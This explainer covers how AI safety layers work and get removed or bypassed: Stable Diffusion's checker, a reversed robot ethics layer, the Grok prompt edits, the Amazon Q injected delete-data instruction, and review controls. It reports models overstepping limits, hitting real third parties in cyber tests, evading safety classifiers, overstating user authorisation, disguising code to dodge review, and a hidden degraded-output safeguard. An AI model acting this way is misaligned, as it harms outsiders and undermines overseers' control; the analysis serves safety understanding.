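# Removing or Bypassing an AI System's Safety Layer: Why Developers Restrict It, and How

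## What is an AI system's safety layer, and what does it mean to remove it?

The safety layer of an AI system is the set of parts meant to prevent, limit or report harmful behaviour. An older name, from robotics, is the "ethics layer". A chat assistant or an image generator usually has several separate safeguards, so the word "layer" is misleading. Some safeguards are inside the model, some are in ordinary software around it, and some are only written rules. What it takes to remove a safeguard depends largely on where it is.

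The core of such a product is a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people send requests to it through a website or an API (a connection for other programs). The model is only part of the product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, treats a full system as the model together with its interfaces, infrastructure, guardrails and governance, and describes the model code as a small fraction of the whole.

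An AI system and its safeguards reach the user through a software supply chain: source code, components from other projects, the build that turns code into a working program, packaging, distribution and deployment. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes to a software project. Safeguards can be lost at any stage of the chain. The chains behind open-weight models tend to be longer, with many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives a single actor more opportunity to introduce a harmful change and makes it harder to determine afterwards who is accountable.

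### Five places where safeguards sit

Developers stack safeguards because each one has known flaws. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining measures in training, in the finished product and in monitoring after release, so that one may catch what another misses. The commercial version of Claude, the model of the US company Anthropic, has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Across AI products generally, safeguards fall into five groups by location.

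The deepest safeguards are in the model's weights. Once a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to refuse certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like those rated highly. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the initial training text so that the model never learns it. No line of code contains either safeguard, so changing one means changing the weights, usually through further training, known as fine-tuning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

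A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It runs on the same machine as the product.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the business or person running the product, gives the model before any user speaks to it. The operator of a homework helper might use it to rule out gambling advice. These instructions work only because training made the model tend to obey them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained these two open-weight models to prioritize system instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

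An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its words, so the software around it may restrict which tools it can use, pause for a person's approval before a risky step, and keep a log for people or other programs to monitor.

The last place is a contract, the acceptable use policy. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* describes such a policy as a developer's rules on how people may use a model, which become binding through the terms of service or the licence. These rules apply to the user's conduct, whereas trained refusals and filters act on the model's behaviour. A developer can enforce the rules by limiting a user's queries or banning their account, but only if the user has one.

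| Where the safeguard sits | Who can change it | Would anyone notice? | Can someone undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy and the skill | Often only through testing, since the altered model may otherwise work as before | The developer can restore an earlier version on its own servers but cannot recall copies |
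| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the software around the model | The operator can see it in code and logs; users may notice only that more gets through | Yes, by restoring the filter; harmful output from the gap remains |
| System prompt | The operator | Users rarely see the text, so mostly the operator's own staff | Yes, by editing the text |
| Permission checks and monitoring around an agent | The operator, the maintainers of the agent software, sometimes the user | Yes, while logging works; switching off the log also hides later events | The setting, yes; the agent's actions in the meantime, perhaps not |
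| Use rules in a contract | The developer, or both parties by agreement | The parties know; the public may not | Yes, by new terms, though past use stands |

The public has the blind spot in the last row because, as Klyman notes, a company in a restricted industry may negotiate a more permissive private contract, while regulators and the public see only the published policy.

### Removal, bypass and authorised exception

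People use the phrase "took the safety off" a chatbot for quite different events. In a bypass, one request or action gets past a safeguard that stays in place. For example, a user might reword a question and get an answer the chatbot normally refuses to give, but the chatbot will still refuse the next person who asks plainly. Bypasses are common. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, that attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time, although the rate was falling.

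Removal is a lasting change that disables the safeguard for everyone using that copy of the system. If a shop deletes the output filter from its customer-service chatbot, every customer gets unfiltered answers, whether or not they want them. Someone who deliberately removes the trained refusals from an open-weight model creates a safety-stripped model, which they can share like any other file.

In an authorised exception, someone entitled to do so loosens a safeguard for a named user or purpose. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Such an exception does not change other customers'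 safeguards. The distinction between an exception and removal is less clear when the customer runs its own service, because a permanent exception for a company with a million users is close to removal for those users.

### Four tests of removability

Whether a safeguard can be removed depends on the person and on which copy of the system they have. The four tests for a particular case are access, visibility, reversibility and authority.

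A person has access to a component if they can reach and change it. An engineer with permission to edit the filter's code has access, but a visitor to the website does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though it grants that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish it, so ordinary users can download the result without needing that skill. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model that stays on the developer's servers, and this too can override its safety training.

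Visibility means whether anyone else would notice the removal. Deleting a filter from a company's shared code normally leaves a record that colleagues can read, but the developer can't see the same deletion on a private computer.

To reverse the removal of a safeguard, a developer has to restore it and withdraw the copies that lack it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

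Authority is the right to make the change, whether it comes from a job, a contract, a licence or the law. It is the only one of the four that concerns permission, and it often doesn't come with ability. An engineer who can edit the filter may need approval to switch it off, and a safety manager with the right to order a change may not know how to make it.

A safeguard is most vulnerable to removal when someone can reach it unobserved and nobody can undo the removal. The only remaining barrier is that the person isn't authorized to remove it, which stops only people who respect that limit.

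### One model, two places to run it

The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Suppose a company offers it as a chat assistant on its website, and a customer later downloads the same weights and runs them at home.

On the website, the customer has agreed to terms of service and signed in. Each message passes through the company's input filter. The software then places the company's system prompt before the message and sends both to the model. The model answers or refuses according to its training. An output filter checks the answer, and the company keeps a log. If the assistant can use tools, the company's code determines which ones. Customers who keep asking for forbidden things may lose their account.

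The weights on the home laptop are identical to the company's, so the model keeps its trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge that come from filtering the training text. The download doesn't include the filters, the log or the permission checks, which were programs on the company's servers. It also lacks the company's system prompt. The model still ranks system instructions above the user's, but now the user writes both. The website's terms no longer apply to use on the laptop. The model's own licence and usage policy still apply, but no provider monitors use, and there is no account to suspend.

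The customer left most of the safety layer behind just by moving the file, though they have not yet removed anything in the strict sense. Tse and colleagues make the strong general claim that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer controlling the interface between the user and the model. The trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, which the customer can now alter.

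OpenAI acknowledges this gap, telling developers and businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections around the models it serves itself. It chose the term "model card" over "system card" because other people would build the systems. Whoever runs a copy of the downloaded weights now decides whether to add safeguards. A careful operator can restore filters, logs and permission checks, and a hospital or bank may well build stricter ones than the original developer had.

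The same model is often available by both routes. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its website and API in July 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 27 July (Kimi, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), far too many to run on a laptop, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that runs it on its own servers.

### An early detachable safeguard

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, came with a safety classifier that users could disable, according to the trade publication ActuIA. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the classifier was "included by default" in the software package and that its parameters could be "readily adjusted".

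The classifier, known as the safety checker, filtered the model's outputs. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation, explains that the checker compared each generated image with a fixed set of unsuitable concepts. Its designers kept the concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The model could still produce unsuitable images, and the checker only screened them before they reached the user.

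Many people ran Stable Diffusion through Diffusers, a software library that the company Hugging Face maintains. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the checker as a separate component that estimates whether an image could be offensive or harmful. A later page, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, describes a companion setting, on by default, that controls whether the program requires the checker. The program also returns a flag for each image, or an empty value if no check took place, so only the person running the software can tell whether the checker is working. By the four tests, the checker was about as removable as a safeguard can be, except that it was easy to put back. Authority was hardly an obstacle because the developer had invited adjustment, though the licence still set rules for how people could use the model.

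The same page documents a variant of the generator that steers images away from listed concepts during generation, at any of four strengths. Hugging Face has since deprecated this variant, so people can still use it, but the maintainers no longer test it or accept changes to it. A safeguard can fall out of use this way without anyone deciding to remove it.

Stability AI later moved some of the protection into the model. For version 2, it removed nude images from the training data, and users protested. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of one online community who objected that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, who then led the company, replied that no critic had explained why a model should contain both sexual material and images of children. He also pointed out that users could train the missing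 material back in, so the new safeguard was harder to remove than the old one but still removable. According to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, the company has more recently tested models before release and, if it found a harmful capability, trained the model further to remove the concept.

Detachable checkers are still in use, often on a hosting company's servers. Replicate, for example, runs other developers' models for paying customers. According to its *Safety checking*, the company keeps the checker on for anyone generating images through its website with SDXL (a later Stable Diffusion model) or Flux (a rival from Black Forest Labs). Customers who use the API can turn it off, because it sometimes flags harmless images. The checker does much the same job as in 2022, but the host now decides which customers can disable it.

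## Why do developers guard the safety layer more strictly than other code?

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe a robot that helps a person win a simple game. They were working on an "ethical layer", a program that supplements a robot's ordinary controller and can prevent or impose actions. By changing one line of the robot's code, they made it compete with the person, and then trick the person into losing.

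The researchers based the game on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. Two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, moved around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, a correct one that stood for a reward and a wrong one that stood for a penalty. A red robot played a human who did not know which was which and set off towards one of them. A blue robot, which carried the ethical layer, knew the answer.

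The layer's three modules ran about once a second. The generation module lists five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. The prediction module simulates the result of each action. It infers the human's target from her direction of movement, extends both robots' paths, and assumes she will go wherever the blue robot points. The evaluation module scores each predicted result and imposes the best action on the robot if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

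The score q depends on d, the predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t))), with β = 10 and t = 0.25

The constant t is the distance at which the score is one half, and β sets how steeply the score rises around that distance. A human who ends up at the wrong button has d = 0, so q = 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. For a human who ends up one metre from it, q = 1/(1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999.

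The module calculates one score for the human and another for the robot, and a single line of code determines which one counts. In the ethical version, only the human's score counts. If she is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing scores 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scores about 0.999, so the robot points. When Vanderelst and Winfield used the robot's score instead, the robot walked to the correct button itself, whatever she did. When they put a minus sign in front of her score, the score was −0.08 if she lost and about −0.999 if she won. Because losing now had the higher score, the robot pointed her away from the correct button if she was approaching it and did nothing if she was already going wrong.

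This is a small demonstration. The paper plots three repetitions of each situation, and the red robot followed every pointing gesture, which a real person might stop doing after losing once. The experimenters also reversed the layer's goal rather than removing the layer. The blue robot had no goal of its own at the start of a trial, so without the layer it would presumably have stood still. With the goal reversed, it could do harm because it kept the ability to predict what the human would do, which it had needed to help her.

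Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which a robot would have to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that regulation and legislation are needed, because people are responsible for a robot's behaviour.

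Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines might themselves behave ethically, have since argued over whether to build such machines at all. In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticised six common reasons for building them, including the claim that moral machines would prevent immoral use. Eight researchers, including Winfield, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the research was worthwhile but disagreed about why. Winfield treated it as a scientific question about whether anyone can model moral behaviour in a computer, and remained sceptical about putting such machines into the real world. Susan and Michael Anderson wanted machines that could not act unethically, and wanted the designers and builders to be blamed for any bad behaviour. The Bristol experiments suggest that machines incapable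 of acting unethically would be hard to build, since the aggressive robot needed only abilities that the ethical one already had.

### Small edits with large effects

A short edit can disable or reverse a language model's filter, system prompt or permission check, although the model has no single line of code like the one in the Bristol robot. In 2025, edits to the system prompt of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed what the chatbot told the public.

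Anthropic's releases in June 2026 show how much can depend on the parts of an AI system outside the model's weights. The company launched one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the pair's tests and risks, confirms that their weights are the same. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are filters that recognise particular topics. When they detect cybersecurity work in Anthropic's own apps, the software sends the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

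On tests of skills such as developing exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed at about the level of Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 usually produced the responses. The gap in hacking ability between the public version and the restricted one therefore comes from the classifiers.

The case for guarding the safety layer more strictly depends on whether ordinary code review and testing would catch the loss of a safeguard. The potential for great damage is not enough to justify stricter rules, because one wrong character in a payment system can also do great damage, and most companies handle that risk with ordinary review and testing.

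### Why ordinary tests miss the loss

Users soon notice most serious software faults, because a page does not load or a payment fails. They may not notice that a chatbot's safety filter is missing, because it still answers questions, writes code and summarises documents. Some may even think the chatbot has improved, since it no longer refuses harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic's figures for its two configurations give a rough measure of this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. On a harder variant they scored 80.3% and 80%, and on a test of operating a computer both scored 85%. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets coding tasks in a command-line environment. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts on that test, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8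 finished the task. A team that judged a release by these scores alone would see no fault in Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and might prefer it.

Safeguards in a system prompt are just as easy to overlook. The same card reports that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic dealt with most of this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, while it worked on a fix in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also found that safety instructions in the website's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. An employee who shortened that prompt to save money could bring back the earlier problems without changing any coding score.

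Dedicated safety tests, which ordinary code rarely needs, can detect such a loss, and Anthropic runs many of them. That gives developers less reason to ban changes to the safety layer outright and more reason to require these tests before accepting a change.

### What the safety evaluations cover

Results from tests run with safeguards on may not apply once someone removes those safeguards, and developers sometimes give this as a reason for strict control. The reason doesn't cover all testing, however. Anthropic decides for each test whether to run it with safeguards on or off, and it measured some of the most serious dangers with them off.

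Anthropic's expert testers mostly used an early "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 to assess biological and chemical weapons risks. The company had removed this version's safeguards against harmful requests to find out how much the model could help someone when it did not refuse. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also decided to treat the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons.

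The company nevertheless judged the risk of catastrophe from known weapons to be low, though not negligible, because of its protections. These include real-time classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, and security against theft of the weights. Turning off the classifiers would not change the findings about what the model can do, but it would invalidate the conclusion that the public can safely use it, which assumes that the classifiers are working. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) makes the same point about the latest pair, stating that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

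Strict control over employees' changes addresses only part of this risk. According to the June card, a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Rules about who may edit a filter would not prevent such an attack.

### Harm to people outside the contract

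A safeguard often protects people who have never used the product, such as the owner of a computer that someone attacks with a model's help, or the subject of a faked image. By contrast, an employee who breaks a shopping site's search function mostly harms the company and its customers. Because the person who removes a safeguard gets the convenience while someone else suffers the harm, that person's judgement is a poor guide to whether removal is worth it. If the model is downloadable, it may also be impossible to recall the copies.

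Recent testing accidents have affected people outside the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards used in the general-release models and had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

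In four other cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real third parties. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during security tests built by the same partner. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The tests also ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

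The incidents are good evidence that harm can reach people who had no part in the decision to loosen a safeguard. They are weaker evidence for the value of the safeguards, because none of the incidents could have happened without internet access, and because release safeguards exist mainly to stop users from misusing a model, whereas here the model went beyond its instructions. In the September card, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

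Some other software can also harm third parties. The code that controls a car's brakes, for example, protects pedestrians who never agreed to any risk. The comparison supports strict control of the safety layer, but it also suggests that developers should decide which changes to restrict based on the harm each change could do, wherever in the product it is made.

### Fixed rules and the values in them

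A fixed rule may help staff resist pressure. Suppose a manager wants a filter turned off the night before a launch because it is blocking an important customer. An engineer who has no authority to make exceptions can say so, instead of having to win a rushed argument about this case with someone more senior. This reasoning is plausible, but it is based on general experience of workplaces, not measurements of AI companies. Pressure to launch can also make safeguards stricter. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

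Some of the pressure now comes from AI agents trying to finish a task. In one example from the June card, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Such events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal. Because an agent can persuade itself that an exception is justified, developers have good reason to use a check that it cannot alter.

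But restricting who may edit a safety layer protects whatever values its developers put into it, and doesn't show that those values are right. In Bristol, "ethical" meant that only the human's result counted. Another designer might have given some weight to both players, or let the human make her own mistakes. Anthropic trains Claude towards values set out in Claude's constitution, a document the company publishes.

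Some of the machine ethicists who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed limits that partly answer this. Poulsen and colleagues report that Adam Poulsen would let machines make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, because he thinks there are no absolute moral truths to give them. The Andersons recommended keeping people involved where the ethics is in dispute. On this view, a developer has a strong claim to set a fixed rule against helping with biological weapons, because few people would oppose it. The claim is weaker for rules on nudity in art, which Stable Diffusion users protested, and weaker still where the developer profits from the rule.

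### The dispute over help with rival AI

Anthropic faced that last charge in June 2026. The original system card for Fable 5, published with the model on 9 June, disclosed a safeguard against using the model for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. It covered tasks such as building systems to train large models and designing AI chips. When the safeguard detected such a request, the model would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not know. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage the next day, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length.

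Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development overall, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", a concern it had already published in February. Its terms of service prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also be effective against the people most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

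Anthropic's covert capability limits drew fierce criticism, including from safety experts who usually side with the company, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company anti-science. But *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, granted that Anthropic was entitled to impose its cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when triggered, and was consistent in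 doing so.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The restriction remained, but requests that triggered the safeguard would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as with cybersecurity and biology, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company also updated its description of the safeguard in the system card to match, according to the changelog for 11 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the openness but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

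The revised card still has a section on the "initial version of our competitive use safeguards", a phrase that fits the critics' reading better than the safety rationale. According to the section, the hidden version changed the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model, although the launched version did not increase that distress.

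Both motives were probably present. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the restriction may be partly competitive and that Anthropic still has legitimate reasons for it. This is a fair defence of a company deciding what to sell, but a poor one for hiding the restriction, because users who cannot see when a safeguard is applied cannot judge whose interests it serves. The June change fixed that problem, but the conflict of interest remained.

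The same conflict affects outside scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. This may well be true, but a company protecting its lead would give the same explanation.

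### How much depends on the safeguards?

Strict control makes less sense if the safeguards do little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raise that possibility in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to its judgement.

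METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the non-public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

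Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the company's protections "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that the company already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from severe misalignment that the company has not discovered and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

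METR's finding concerns a model acting on its own unintended aims, so it does not extend to every safeguard. It counts most against the monitoring and permission checks around agents, where a developer might be strictly guarding something that does not yet work very well. Refusals and topic filters mostly limit how people can misuse a model. Anthropic's tests of such misuse show large differences with the safeguards on and off, at least in cybersecurity.

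Limited capability is also a temporary protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines the danger that AI could take over or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As models improve, any case for their safety has to rely less on what they cannot do and more on safeguards that someone could remove.

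## How do maintainers keep an unreviewed change out of a release?

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records each change, its author and its date. System prompts and filter settings can be stored there too, as short text files. To change something, a developer works on a separate version, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main branch. A colleague reads the proposal, automated tests run, and a maintainer accepts ("merges") it. Later the team builds a release from the main branch and ships it to users. In 2025 xAI and Amazon both let changes reach the public without proper review. The xAI change was to its own system prompt, and the Amazon change was made with a stolen credential.

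### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should because xAI let users see its prompts. This allowed users to find the edit, but only after one employee had changed what the chatbot told the public.

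Someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change. The company did not say who was responsible or how they got past the review.

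xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss. Only the extra checks would act before a change goes live. The monitoring team shortens the time a bad prompt stays up, and so does publication, provided the published prompt is the one actually running. The statement gave no detail about the checks, although by May xAI already had a review rule and needed a way to make it binding.

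Both edits added an instruction, and users noticed because the instruction was visible or the answers were strange. If an employee had deleted a safety instruction instead, users might well have missed it, just as they can miss the loss of a filter.

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant with an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, an outsider changed the extension's public code to instruct the AI agent to delete the user's data, and Amazon shipped the change. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

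*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the failure to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". A token is a password that one program uses to log in to another. This one belonged to Amazon's automated build system and gave more access than it should have. The outsider used it to commit code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from working. It replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0.

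AWS's bulletins give the date of the disclosure but not of the intrusion. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* gives the dates when the bad version was available, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives the last date in the sequence.

| Date in July 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The outsider's change enters the repository | TechRadar |
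| 17 | Amazon publishes version 1.84.0 with the change in it | TechTarget |
| 19 | Version 1.84.0 is no longer available | TechTarget |
| 23 | AWS publishes its first bulletin | AWS |
| 25 | AWS updates that bulletin and issues another about its build service | AWS |
| 30 | The public vulnerability record appears, with a severity of "medium" | INCIBE |

AWS said no customers lost data. A person claiming to have written the instruction told reporters it was deliberately disabled and meant to expose Amazon's lax security. Whether the error was deliberate or accidental, the damage was prevented by that error and not by Amazon's own controls. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information criticized the disclosure, writing that if the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would own up, the company failed the test.

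The inserted instruction was in English. David Strauss, chief architect of the web company Pantheon, told TechTarget that with AI, almost anything a project ships, even a line of ordinary text, could affect how the software behaves. A change to a text file can therefore deserve as much of a reviewer's attention as a change to code.

### One threshold change, from proposal to release

Suppose a chat assistant has an output filter that scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and blocks anything at 0.70 or above. An engineer tired of complaints about blocked first-aid advice proposes raising the threshold to 0.95, which would let answers scoring between 0.70 and 0.95 reach users. The edit changes two digits in a settings file, and a hurried reader might think it makes the filter stricter because the number goes up.

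Someone who knows what the threshold does has to hear about the edit. On GitHub, a project can keep an owners file, which lists the people responsible for each folder or file. When the engineer opens a pull request that touches the filter's folder, GitHub automatically asks the safety team for a review. GitHub's *About code owners* explains several limits. The last matching line in the list takes precedence, so a broad line added at the bottom can reassign the safety team's folder to someone else. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax. The list also needs its own owner, because otherwise anyone with write access to the repository can edit it. And if the threshold is in a general settings file outside the safety team's folder, GitHub won't ask the team for a review. An owners file by itself only requests a review, so it could have alerted a colleague to Grok's February edit but would not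 have blocked it.

Administrators can protect the main branch by requiring reviews. Collaborators can then change that branch only through a pull request with enough approvals, so the engineer can't simply push the new threshold. This would have stopped the February edit if Grok's live prompt came only from a protected branch. It might have stopped the Amazon change too. Matt Moore of Chainguard, a supply-chain security company, told TechTarget that the attack "might never have been possible" with robust branch protection, enforced signatures or better handling of credentials.

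The May edit to Grok is harder to judge because xAI has not explained how the review process was circumvented. GitHub's *About protected branches* says that branch restrictions do not apply to administrators by default, though a project can extend the restrictions to them. Doing so would have blocked one possible method, an administrator bypassing review, but would not have stopped someone who could edit the prompt on a live server.

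A second reviewer is useful only if the approval covers the version that ships. Suppose the safety team tests the filter and agrees to 0.75, and the engineer then changes the file to 0.95. GitHub offers a setting that cancels earlier approvals when new changes arrive, and a milder one that requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest version to approve it. Without either setting, 0.95 could ship under the approval given for 0.75. At Level 4, the highest for source code in the graded supply-chain standard SLSA, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of each change on a protected branch. An approval also counts only for the branch it was given on, so permission to try 0.95 on an experimental branch would not extend to the release.

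Who reviews a change also matters. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* recommends accepting approvals only from listed code owners, because otherwise anyone with write access can approve a change, even without the right expertise. On GitHub, listing two code owners does not require both to approve, since either one's approval is enough. In the February case, a second reviewer would have seen an instruction that shielded the company's owner from criticism. Many colleagues would have questioned it, but some might have hesitated to.

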